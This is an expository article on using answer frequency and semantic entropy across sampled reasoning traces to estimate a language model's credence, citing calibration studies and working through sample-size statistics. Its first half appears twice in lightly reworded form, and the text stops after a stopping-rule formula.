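# Answer frequency across sampled reasoning traces as an estimate of a language model's credence

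## Why token probabilities stop serving as credences once a model reasons at length

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. To write, the software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Many current models write a long passage of working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Because each token is drawn at random, two runs on the same question can reason differently and reach different answers. The share of independent runs that end in a given answer is its answer frequency. If 70 of 100 runs on a chemistry question end in "B", then B has an answer frequency of 0.7, which might be taken as the model's credence in B. In philosophy, a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainly false)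 to 1 (certainly true).

Running a model a hundred times to get one number takes a lot of compute, and the network already computes token probabilities at every step. For short answers from some models, those probabilities serve quite well as credences, but they stop doing so once the model writes a long reasoning trace before answering.

### What a one-letter answer can carry

Developers first train a language model to predict text, mostly web pages, books and code, which produces a base model. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of helpful replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the replies that people prefer. Reasoning models usually also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the training program samples complete outputs, checks each final answer automatically, and assigns a reward of 1 if the answer is correct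 and 0 otherwise. It then adjusts the network to make rewarded outputs more likely, which also changes how often each answer comes up.

When a base model is given a question with options labelled A to D, followed by "Answer:", its whole answer is one token. The probabilities of the four letters add up to nearly 1, and a model that predicts text well should give each letter a probability that matches how often it would be the right continuation. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using base models of up to 52 billion parameters. On a large and varied collection of multiple-choice tasks, the biggest models' letter probabilities came close to the rate at which those letters were correct. The match improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt.

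How well a model's token probabilities match its accuracy depends a good deal on the question format. The model has to see the options before it answers, because otherwise the probability of one answer is split among its paraphrases ("Washington", "George Washington, the first US president"). Replacing an option with "none of the above" made the match noticeably worse, and so did later training. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reports that RLHF models looked miscalibrated, but that a single temperature adjustment, which rescales all the network's raw scores by one constant, corrected this fairly well on several tests. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) likewise reports that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of a Llama model's probabilities, in this case a model with 70 billion parameters.

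Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) make a decent case, in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, that the probability of an immediate answer can reflect graded evidence, and not just a crude preference that matches accuracy on average. They showed models simple images, controlled how strongly each image favoured one of two answers, and recorded the difference between the raw scores (logits) of the two answer tokens. Qwen 2.5 7B, which answers without a reasoning trace, was more likely to be right when this difference was larger, even among images of equal nominal difficulty. As the images got easier, the difference grew on trials the model got right and shrank on trials it got wrong. A noisy internal measure of the evidence would produce this pattern, because noise on an easy image would rarely push the measure far towards the wrong answer. The tasks were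 very simple, however, and the full pattern did not appear in complex visual reasoning.

### Calibration and discrimination

A good confidence score needs both calibration and discrimination, and it can easily have one without the other. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, so 70% of the answers with confidence 0.7 should be right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its scale. A model that gets 70% of a test right and assigns 0.7 to every answer has perfect calibration and no discrimination. If a calibrated model ranks its answers well, halving every score keeps the ranking but ruins the calibration.

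Three measures recur in this literature.

| Measure | How to compute it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting by bin size | Half the answers have confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, the other half confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6: ECE is 0.05 |
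| Brier score | Average the squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong | Confidence 0.8 costs 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong |
| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | The chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one | Right answers at 0.9 and 0.6, wrong ones at 0.7 and 0.3: the right answer wins 3 of 4 pairs, so 0.75 |

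ECE measures only calibration, AUROC measures only discrimination, and the Brier score combines the two. Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score. A score of 0.5 on every yes-or-no question gives a Brier score of 0.25, and random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5. ECE can be low even when nearly all the scores are close to one value, in which case a user can't use them to decide which answers to doubt.

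### The probability of a whole trace

When a model reasons before answering, the two obvious places to look for a probability are the whole trace and the answer token at its end.

The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and all earlier tokens. A trace of 5,000 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.2 per token (natural logarithms) has probability e^−1000, or roughly 10^−434. A trace half as long, with the same average and the same conclusion, has probability e^−500, which is larger by a factor of about 10^217. This difference comes entirely from length, so a trace's probability cannot serve as a sensible credence in its answer.

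The figures in this example are plausible. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 8,000 traces from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and got an average of 3,761 tokens on competition mathematics and 2,081 on grade-school word problems. For the average log-probability of −0.2, a useful comparison is *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, in which Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is the average negative log-probability of the token drawn, at over a million positions in traces by Qwen3-8B. Half the positions had an entropy below 0.01, but a fifth had more than 0.672, which is enough by itself to bring the average log-probability down to about −0.13 or lower.

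The usual way to correct for length is to average the log-probability over the tokens. For a log-probability of −1,000 over 5,000 tokens, this gives −0.2 per token, or a probability of e^−0.2 = 0.82. That figure is the geometric mean probability of the next token, so it measures how predictable the prose is, not directly the model's credence in its answer. Most of a trace is very predictable. In 45.9 million tokens from distilled reasoning models, *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total, and that the high-entropy tokens were mainly transitions. In the Qwen3-8B traces, words such as "wait", "however" and "thus" were typical at high-entropy positions.

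The average combines uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about where the argument goes next. A trace loses probability in the same way whether the model's probability is split between "so" and "thus" or between 7 and 12. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, split each next-token distribution into a part for connectives and formatting and a part for content. In models with mathematical pretraining or distillation from a reasoning model, connectives and formatting drove the entropy at 26% to 41% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy. They also found that, in a distilled reasoning model, the choice of connective carried information about the content token after it, so a "wait" can change the direction of the trace.

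A trace's average per-token probability is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many traces per question from PaLM-540B, a Google model, and compared ways of choosing a final answer from them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a plain majority vote got 74.4% right. Weighting each vote by the trace's per-token probability got 74.1%, because those probabilities were nearly equal across traces. Taking the single most likely token at every step, without sampling, got 56.5%. Scoring each answer by the average probability of the traces that reached it, which ignores how many there were, got only 22.1%, so nearly all the useful information in the samples was in the number of traces that reached each answer.

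Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, had models choose the best of ten traces by average log-probability and related scores. They then recomputed the scores after breaking the logical links between steps by hiding earlier steps from the model, shuffling the steps, or having a much smaller model do the scoring. The accuracy of the selected answers generally fell only a little, so the scores mostly measure local fluency.

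Mallappa tested a popular refinement that measures how peaked the next-token distribution is, averages this over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores a trace by its lowest average. At telling right traces from wrong ones for the same problem, this score had an AUROC of 0.585 on the competition problems, compared with 0.715 for simply preferring shorter traces. After controlling for length, the score's AUROC fell to 0.486 on the competition problems, which is about chance, and to 0.520 on the word problems. The result comes from one small model, and only 31 of the 200 competition problems had both right and wrong traces to compare. Still, it agrees with the arithmetic above, because length affects the score even after an averaging step that should have removed its effect.

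### The answer token at the end of a trace

The other candidate is the probability of the final answer token, which worked well for base models. After a trace, the probability of B is conditioned on several thousand tokens of reasoning as well as the question, and that reasoning may well end with "so the answer must be B".

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, assigned to their answer token after reasoning. They used two tasks: CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and OpenAI Moderation, where the model labels a message "Safe" or "Unsafe". For each question they sampled 64 outputs at temperature 1. On CommonsenseQA the answer token's probability exceeded 0.99 in 97.6%, 98.9% and 99.9% of samples,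 from the smallest model to the largest. On the moderation task the shares were 99.8%, 94.6% and 97.2%. The probability was this high whether the answer was right or wrong.

Their explanation is that the answer token extracts a conclusion the trace has already reached. To test this, they took questions on which a model was nearly certain of one label and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from a different question that had led to the opposite label. The answer flipped to match the borrowed reasoning in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new answer again had a probability very close to 1. If the token's probability reflected the model's own assessment of the question, the conflict with the borrowed reasoning should have lowered it.

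Yaldiz and colleagues also compared two ways of further training the same checkpoints on 500 examples per task. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained them to output the correct label without a reasoning trace. RLVR let them reason and rewarded correct labels. Each cell below gives accuracy, then ECE, both in per cent.

| Task | Model | Before | After SFT | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1.7B | 67.5 / 29.9 | 68.6 / 7.4 | 73.7 / 24.4 |
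| CommonsenseQA | 4B | 77.0 / 21.0 | 79.1 / 8.8 | 81.8 / 17.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8B | 80.5 / 16.8 | 81.3 / 6.0 | 83.8 / 14.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1.7B | 82.2 / 16.2 | 83.7 / 3.5 | 87.8 / 12.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 4B | 74.1 / 24.3 | 87.5 / 5.3 | 89.0 / 11.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8B | 81.8 / 17.3 | 88.1 / 3.9 | 88.8 / 10.7 |

RLVR gave higher accuracy throughout, but SFT gave much lower expected calibration error (ECE). SFT also had the lower ECE for every model on two further datasets not used in training. RLVR did reduce ECE from the starting point, but almost entirely because the models made fewer mistakes, while their confidence stayed where it was. A model that put probability 1 on every answer would have an ECE equal to its error rate, and the RLVR models come close to this. On the moderation task, the smallest RLVR model is wrong 12.2% of the time and has an ECE of 12.2%. In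 the other RLVR results, the two figures are within about two percentage points of each other.

The table does not cleanly compare one reward with another, because the RLVR models produce a reasoning trace before answering and the SFT models do not.

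## Why token probabilities stop serving as credences once a model reasons at length

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. To write, the software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Many current models produce a long passage of working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Because each token in the trace is drawn at random from the model's distribution, two runs on the same question can reason differently and reach different answers. The share of independent runs that end in a given answer is its answer frequency. If 70 of 100 runs on a chemistry question end in "B", then B has an answer frequency of 0.7, and one might take 0.7 as the model's credence in B. Credence is a philosophical term for a degree of belief in a proposition,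 on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

Estimating a credence from a hundred runs takes a lot of compute, and the network already computes probabilities at every step. For short answers from some models, those probabilities work quite well as credences. They stop doing so when the model writes a long reasoning trace before answering.

### What a one-letter answer can carry

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of helpful replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards replies that people prefer. Reasoning models often go through a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the training program samples complete outputs, automatically checks each final answer, and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. It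 then adjusts the network to make rewarded outputs more likely, which also changes how often the model gives each answer.

When a base model is given a question with options A to D, followed by "Answer:", its whole answer is one token. If the model has learned to predict text well, the probability it gives each letter should match how often that letter is the right continuation. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested this on models of up to 52 billion parameters. On a large and varied set of multiple-choice tasks, the biggest models' letter probabilities were close to the rates at which those letters were correct. The match improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt.

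How well token probabilities match accuracy depends a good deal on the question's format. The model has to see the options before it answers, because otherwise the probability of one answer is split among its paraphrases ("Washington", "George Washington, the first US president"). Replacing an option with "none of the above" made the match noticeably worse. Later training can also worsen it. Kadavath and colleagues found that RLHF models looked miscalibrated, but that a temperature adjustment, which rescales all the network's raw scores by one constant, made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) also reports that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's probabilities.

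An answer's probability can match accuracy on average and still reflect a crude preference rather than the strength of the evidence. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested for sensitivity to evidence in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*. They showed models simple images, controlled how strongly each image favoured one of two answers, and recorded the difference between the raw scores (logits) of the two answer tokens. In Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered without a reasoning trace, a larger difference went with a better chance of being right, even among images of equal nominal difficulty. As the images got easier, the difference grew when the model was right and shrank when it was wrong. A noisy internal measure of the evidence would produce this pattern, because when noise causes an error on an easy image, it usually tips the measure only slightly towards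 the wrong answer. The tasks were very simple, and the full pattern did not appear in complex visual reasoning, but the results make a decent case that the probability of an immediate answer can reflect graded evidence.

### Calibration and discrimination

A good confidence score needs both calibration and discrimination, and it can easily have one without the other. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, so 70% of the answers given confidence 0.7 should be right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale. A model that gets 70% of a test right and assigns 0.7 to every answer has perfect calibration but no discrimination. If a model's scores are calibrated and rank answers well, halving them all preserves the ranking but ruins the calibration.

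Three measures recur in this literature.

| Measure | How to compute it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting by bin size | Half the answers have confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, the other half confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6: ECE is 0.05 |
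| Brier score | Average the squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong | Confidence 0.8 costs 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong |
| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | Find the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one | Right answers at 0.9 and 0.6, wrong ones at 0.7 and 0.3: the right answer wins 3 of 4 pairs, so AUROC is 0.75 |

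ECE measures only calibration, AUROC measures only discrimination, and the Brier score combines the two. Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score. Assigning 0.5 to every yes-or-no question gives a Brier score of 0.25, and random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5. ECE can be fairly low even when nearly all the scores are the same, in which case a user can't use them to decide which answers to doubt.

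### The probability of a whole trace

Once a model reasons before answering, the two obvious candidates for its credence are the probability of the whole trace and the probability of the answer token at its end.

The probability of a trace is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the question and the preceding tokens. A trace of 5,000 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.2 per token (natural logarithms) has probability e^−1000, or roughly 10^−434. A trace half as long, with the same average and the same conclusion, has probability e^−500, which is about 10^217 times larger. Trace probability is therefore not a sensible credence in the answer, because it can change this much with length alone.

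The figures in this example are plausible. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 8,000 traces from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The traces averaged 3,761 tokens on competition mathematics and 2,081 on grade-school word problems. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of the next-token distribution at over a million positions in traces by Qwen3-8B. This entropy is the expected negative log-probability of the sampled token, so it can be compared with the −0.2 in the example. Half the positions had an entropy below 0.01, but a fifth had more than 0.672, and that fifth alone brings the average log-probability down to about −0.13 or lower.

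The usual way to correct for length is to average the log-probability over the tokens. For a log-probability of −1,000 over 5,000 tokens, this gives −0.2 per token, or a probability of e^−0.2 ≈ 0.82. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which measures how predictable the text is and doesn't directly measure the model's credence in its answer. Most of a trace is very predictable. In 45.9 million tokens from distilled reasoning models, *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy, and that the high-entropy tokens were mainly transitions. In the Qwen3-8B traces, words such as "wait", "however" and "thus" were typical at high-entropy positions.

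The average combines uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about where the argument goes next. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, split each next-token distribution into a part for connectives and formatting and a part for content. In models with mathematical pretraining or distillation from a reasoning model, connectives and formatting drove the entropy at 26% to 41% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy. In a distilled reasoning model, the choice of connective also carried information about the content token after it, so a "wait" can change where the trace goes. But uncertainty between "so" and "thus" lowers token probabilities in the same way as uncertainty between 7 and 12.

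A trace's average per-token probability is little help in choosing an answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) compares ways of choosing a final answer from many traces sampled per question from Google's PaLM-540B. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a plain majority vote got 74.4% right, compared with 56.5% for taking the single most likely token at every step without sampling. Weighting each vote by the trace's per-token probability got 74.1%, because those probabilities were close to equal across traces. Scoring each answer by the average probability of the traces that reached it, which ignores how many there were, got 22.1%, so nearly all the useful information in the samples was in the number of traces that reached each answer.

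In *Reasoning or Fluency?*, Kim and Kim (2026) selected the best of ten traces by average log-probability and related scores. They then recomputed the scores after hiding earlier steps from the model, shuffling the steps, or having a much smaller model do the scoring. These changes generally reduced the accuracy of the selected answers only a little, so the scores mostly measure local fluency.

Mallappa examined a popular refinement, which measures how peaked the next-token distribution is, averages this over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores a trace by its lowest average. On the competition problems, this score separated right from wrong traces for the same problem with an AUROC of 0.585, while preferring shorter traces gave 0.715. Correcting for length lowered the score's AUROC to 0.486, about chance, on the competition problems and to 0.520 on the word problems. These results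 come from one small model, and only 31 of the 200 competition problems had both right and wrong traces to compare, but they suggest that a score can still depend on length after an averaging step that should have removed its effect.

### The answer token at the end of a trace

The other candidate is the probability of the final answer token, which worked well for base models. After a reasoning trace, the probability of answer B is conditioned on the question and perhaps several thousand tokens of text that end with "so the answer must be B", rather than on the question alone.

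In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that models assign to their answer token after reasoning. They tested three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on two tasks: CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and OpenAI Moderation, where the model labels a message "Safe" or "Unsafe". For each question they sampled 64 outputs at temperature 1 and recorded the answer token's probability in each. On CommonsenseQA that probability exceeded 0.99 in 97.6%, 98.9% and 99.9% of samples, from the smallest model to the largest. On the moderation task the shares were 99.8%, 94.6% and 97.2%. Both right and wrong answers received these extreme probabilities.

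Researchers have proposed that the answer token extracts a conclusion the trace has already reached. To test this, they took questions on which a model was nearly certain of one label and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from a different question that had led to another label. If the token's probability reflected the model's own assessment of the question, the mismatch should have lowered it. Instead, the answer changed to match the substituted reasoning in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new answer again had a probability very close to 1.

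Yaldiz and colleagues also compared two ways of training the same checkpoints further, with 500 examples per task. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained them to output the correct label without a reasoning trace. RLVR let them reason before answering and rewarded correct labels. Each cell below gives accuracy, then ECE, in per cent.

| Task | Model | Before | After SFT | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
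| CommonsenseQA | 1.7B | 67.5 / 29.9 | 68.6 / 7.4 | 73.7 / 24.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 4B | 77.0 / 21.0 | 79.1 / 8.8 | 81.8 / 17.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8B | 80.5 / 16.8 | 81.3 / 6.0 | 83.8 / 14.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1.7B | 82.2 / 16.2 | 83.7 / 3.5 | 87.8 / 12.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 4B | 74.1 / 24.3 | 87.5 / 5.3 | 89.0 / 11.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8B | 81.8 / 17.3 | 88.1 / 3.9 | 88.8 / 10.7 |

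In every row, RLVR gave higher accuracy and SFT gave much lower expected calibration error (ECE). SFT also had the lower ECE for every model on two further datasets not used in training. RLVR did reduce ECE from the starting point, but this was because the models made fewer mistakes, while their confidence stayed where it was. A model that put probability 1 on every answer would have an ECE equal to its error rate, and the RLVR models come close to this. On the moderation task, the smallest RLVR model has an error rate of 12.2% and an ECE of 12.2%, and in the other RLVR cells the two figures are within two points of each other.

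The table compares SFT models that answer without a trace to RLVR models that answer after one, so it can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the trace. The 64-sample test used checkpoints from before either kind of training, which were apparently instruction-tuned. Their scores were already saturated, so the trace seems a likelier cause than the extra round of RLVR. Saturated scores can still be informative. After RLVR, the small departures from 1 in the 8B model's scores gave an AUROC of about 0.77 on the moderation task, whereas the 1.7B model's AUROC was only 0.57. These results come from one model family and from short traces, with outputs capped at 256 tokens during RLVR.

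Other models show the same effect. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a broad knowledge test twice, once asking for the letter alone and once asking for reasoning first. Reasoning raised the probability of the chosen letter in all seven, and raised it more when the letter was wrong. Because reasoning also changes some answers, they separately examined the questions where both prompts produced the same letter. On those questions, expected calibration error rose in every model, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B but only from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

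Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested the mechanism directly in models that answer questions about images. They let Qwen3-VL-8B reason, blanked out every mention of its eventual answer in the trace, and recomputed the probability of that answer. Their measure of discrimination, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one, fell from 0.50 without reasoning to 0.14 with it. Blanking the answer raised it to 0.48, while blanking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Much of the drop therefore came from the answer already appearing in the text just before the token that repeats it.

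### The sum over traces

The uncertainty has to have gone somewhere, and elementary probability shows where. Write q for the question, r for a trace and a for a final answer. Every run follows exactly one trace, so the probability of ending in a is a sum over all possible traces:

P(a | q) = Σ_r P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

The left side is the policy probability of a, the true probability that the model ends in that answer under given sampling settings. On the right, P(r | q) is the probability of the trace, which is tiny and depends on length and wording, and P(a | q, r) is the answer-token probability that Yaldiz and colleagues measured. If P(a | q, r) is always near 1 for the answer that the trace has reached and near 0 for the others, the sum reduces to the total probability of traces that conclude a. Any uncertainty in the model's behaviour then comes from which trace is sampled.

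That sum has too many terms to add up one by one, since a trace with only 100 two-way forks is one of 2^100, or about 10^30, possible traces. Sampling weights the traces automatically because a run produces trace r with probability P(r | q). The fraction of N sampled traces that end in a therefore estimates P(a | q) without computing the probability of any individual trace. The differences in length and phrasing that made individual traces hard to compare no longer matter, because a trace that uses "so" and one that uses "thus" add to the same count if they reach the same answer.

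Suppose 70 of 100 sampled traces conclude B and 30 conclude C, each with an answer-token probability of 0.995. A single trace shows 0.995 for either B or C, depending on which trace is sampled. Counting the answers gives 0.70 for B. Averaging the probability of B over all 100 traces estimates the same quantity and also gives almost exactly 0.70. Because the probability of B at the end of each trace is so close to 0 or 1, the count loses almost nothing by ignoring it.

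Averaging each trace's confidence in its own answer is misleading, because ten traces with ten different answers, each at 0.99, would average to near certainty. Welch and colleagues compared a likelihood score of this kind with the top-answer frequency, the share of samples that agree with the most common answer, using ten samples per question. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, reasoning lowered the discrimination of the likelihood score from 0.44 to 0.28 and raised that of the top-answer frequency from 0.35 to 0.68. The advantage is not universal. On a test of recognising pet breeds, where reasoning did not improve accuracy, the discrimination of the top-answer frequency fell from 0.53 to 0.26.

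Counting answers requires a rule for when two answers are the same. This is trivial for letters and harder for free text, where the usual summary is semantic entropy, the entropy of the distribution over answers after grouping them by meaning. Counts should also be reported with the sampling method because, as *HyPER* (2026) points out, temperature, pruning and the exclusion of unlikely tokens all change the distribution the traces are drawn from. A lower temperature favours likely tokens at every step, and over thousands of tokens that can shift a good deal of probability from one answer to another. Counts at temperature 0.6 and at temperature 1 therefore estimate two different policy probabilities for the same model and question.

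## How answer frequency and semantic entropy are computed, and how precise they are

To estimate answer frequencies, researchers run a model many times on one question and count the answers:

1. Sample n traces independently, with the same prompt and decoding settings each time.
2. Extract the final answer from each trace, for example the first number after "The answer is".
3. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
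4. Divide the number of answers in each group by n.

The largest of these shares is the top-answer frequency. Semantic entropy measures how spread out the shares are:

H = −Σ_i f_i ln f_i

Here f_i is the share of group i. H is 0 when all the samples agree, and ln k when they divide equally among k groups. Natural logarithms give H in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

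The count estimates a policy probability only if the samples are independent. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) defines agreement both as the share of separately sampled traces that reach the majority answer and as the share of agents that reach it after a debate. The second share doesn't estimate the policy probability, because agents that have read each other's answers may converge on one that few of them would have reached alone.

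### From majority votes to semantic entropy

Researchers first counted answers across traces to improve accuracy. In their work on self-consistency, Wang and colleagues sampled 40 traces per question and took the most common answer. They also noticed that accuracy on GSM8K was higher when more traces agreed, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. Their method needed short answers from a fixed set so that a simple program could check whether two answers matched.

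*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) extended the idea to free text. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these strings is 0.94 nats, but over meanings it is only 0.33, because the first two are the same answer. The paper grouped two answers together if a small language model trained to detect entailment judged that each entailed the other in the context of the question. A check by hand of 300 of this model's outputs found it 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. With ten answers per question from a 30-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia questions. Counting the distinct meanings did nearly as well, at 0.79.

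Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and task. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over word sequences. They aimed to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random seed. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is 0, so the method can't flag the error.

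Most of these tests used answers about a sentence long, without a long reasoning trace. For a model that reasons first, it makes sense to extract the final answer before grouping, since two traces can differ in almost every sentence and still agree on the answer. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) extracts the final answers, groups them by mutual entailment, requiring a probability above 0.5 in both directions, and computes the entropy from the group sizes.

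### Likelihood weights and plain counts

The original form of semantic entropy uses token probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues add up the model's probabilities for the sampled sequences in each group, and Farquhar and colleagues then divide each sum by the total so the group weights add up to 1.

Applying this weighting to whole reasoning traces strongly favors shorter ones. If one of twenty long traces is half the length of the others, it gets practically all the weight, and the entropy is near 0 even if the other nineteen all reach a different answer.

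Farquhar and colleagues avoid the extreme case by using the average log-probability per token, which they acknowledge has little theoretical justification. These averages are nearly equal across traces, so weighting by them is much like counting. Weighting by the answer token's probability is also much like counting, because that probability is usually close to 1.

The count-based version gives every sample a weight of 1/n. Farquhar and colleagues introduced it for GPT-4, whose token probabilities were not available at the time, and found that it performed about as well as the weighted version. It seems the better choice for reasoning models, since more probable traces are already sampled more often.

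Token probabilities might still reduce the number of samples needed when outputs are short. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, add up the probabilities of the distinct traces that reach an answer and discard the least likely traces. On four mathematics datasets, this matched the accuracy of majority voting with at most half as many samples. In their analysis, the advantage fades when individual traces are very improbable. For long reasoning traces, the sum over any feasible sample is practically 0, so it can't estimate the answers' policy probabilities, though it might still help rank the answers.

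### Twenty samples, worked through

Suppose twenty samples split 14/4/2 among three answers. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of turning such a split into a confidence score. The table shows all three alongside the plain entropy.

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top-answer frequency (agreement) | 14/20 | 0.70 |
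| First–second distance | 14/20 − 4/20 | 0.50 |
| Count-based semantic entropy | −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.80 nats |
| Entropy-based consistency | 1 − 0.80/ln 3 | 0.27 |

The top-answer frequency does not depend on how the remaining samples are divided. If the most common answer has 50% of the samples, the top-answer frequency is 0.50 whether the second most common has 49% or nine other answers share the remaining half equally. The first–second distance is 0.01 in the first case and about 0.44 in the second.

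Only the top-answer frequency estimates the probability of a particular answer, so it is the natural candidate for a credence. The other summaries describe the whole distribution. The denominator of the entropy-based score is the logarithm of the number of distinct answers observed, so a 14/6 split scores 0.12 and a 14/4/2 split scores 0.27, even though the 14/6 split has lower entropy, meaning its answers are more concentrated. When all the samples agree, the formula divides zero by zero, so the score has to be set to 1 by convention.

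Pishehvar and colleagues instead divide the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, to make results comparable across sample sizes. This has the opposite problem, because the normalised entropy falls as the number of samples grows, even if the split between answers stays the same. For a 70/20/10 split, it is 0.27 with twenty samples and 0.17 with a hundred.

Lyu and colleagues tested the three scores on eleven models and nine reasoning datasets, with 40 samples per question. For GPT-4, the three scores had Brier scores between 0.114 and 0.119, compared with 0.154 for the better of two kinds of stated confidence. Agreement worked best for most of the open models, and first–second distance or entropy worked best for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the three scores mostly differed little.

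### How far twenty samples can be trusted

If an answer has policy probability p, its frequency in n samples has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For p = 0.7 and n = 20, this is about 0.10. The 95% Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples than the usual plus or minus two standard errors, runs from 0.48 to 0.85. So the 14 out of 20 in the example could come from a model that gives the answer half the time or one that gives it more than 80% of the time.

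Other answers can also have substantial probability even when all the samples agree. If their combined probability were 14%, twenty samples would still all agree about 5% of the time, since 0.86^20 ≈ 0.05. The last column of the table gives this upper bound on their combined probability for different sample sizes.

| Samples | 95% Wilson interval when 70% agree | Probability that other answers could have when all agree |
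|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 to 0.89 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.48 to 0.85 | 14% |
| 40 | 0.55 to 0.82 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.60 to 0.78 | 3% |

The Wilson interval assumes that the answer was chosen before the samples were drawn, but the top answer is picked afterwards because it came up most often, which biases its frequency upwards. With a single sample, the top-answer frequency is always 1. If two answers each have a policy probability of 0.5, the larger share averages 0.62 with ten samples, 0.59 with twenty and 0.54 with a hundred. One remedy is to pick the top answer from half of the samples and measure its frequency in the other half, though this increases the standard error.

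It can take many samples even to find out which answer the model is most likely to give. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, derive a stopping rule that samples until the leader is reliably ahead. If the two most likely answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂ and the acceptable chance of error is ε, the expected number of samples is roughly

N ≈ 2(p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)² × ln(1/ε)

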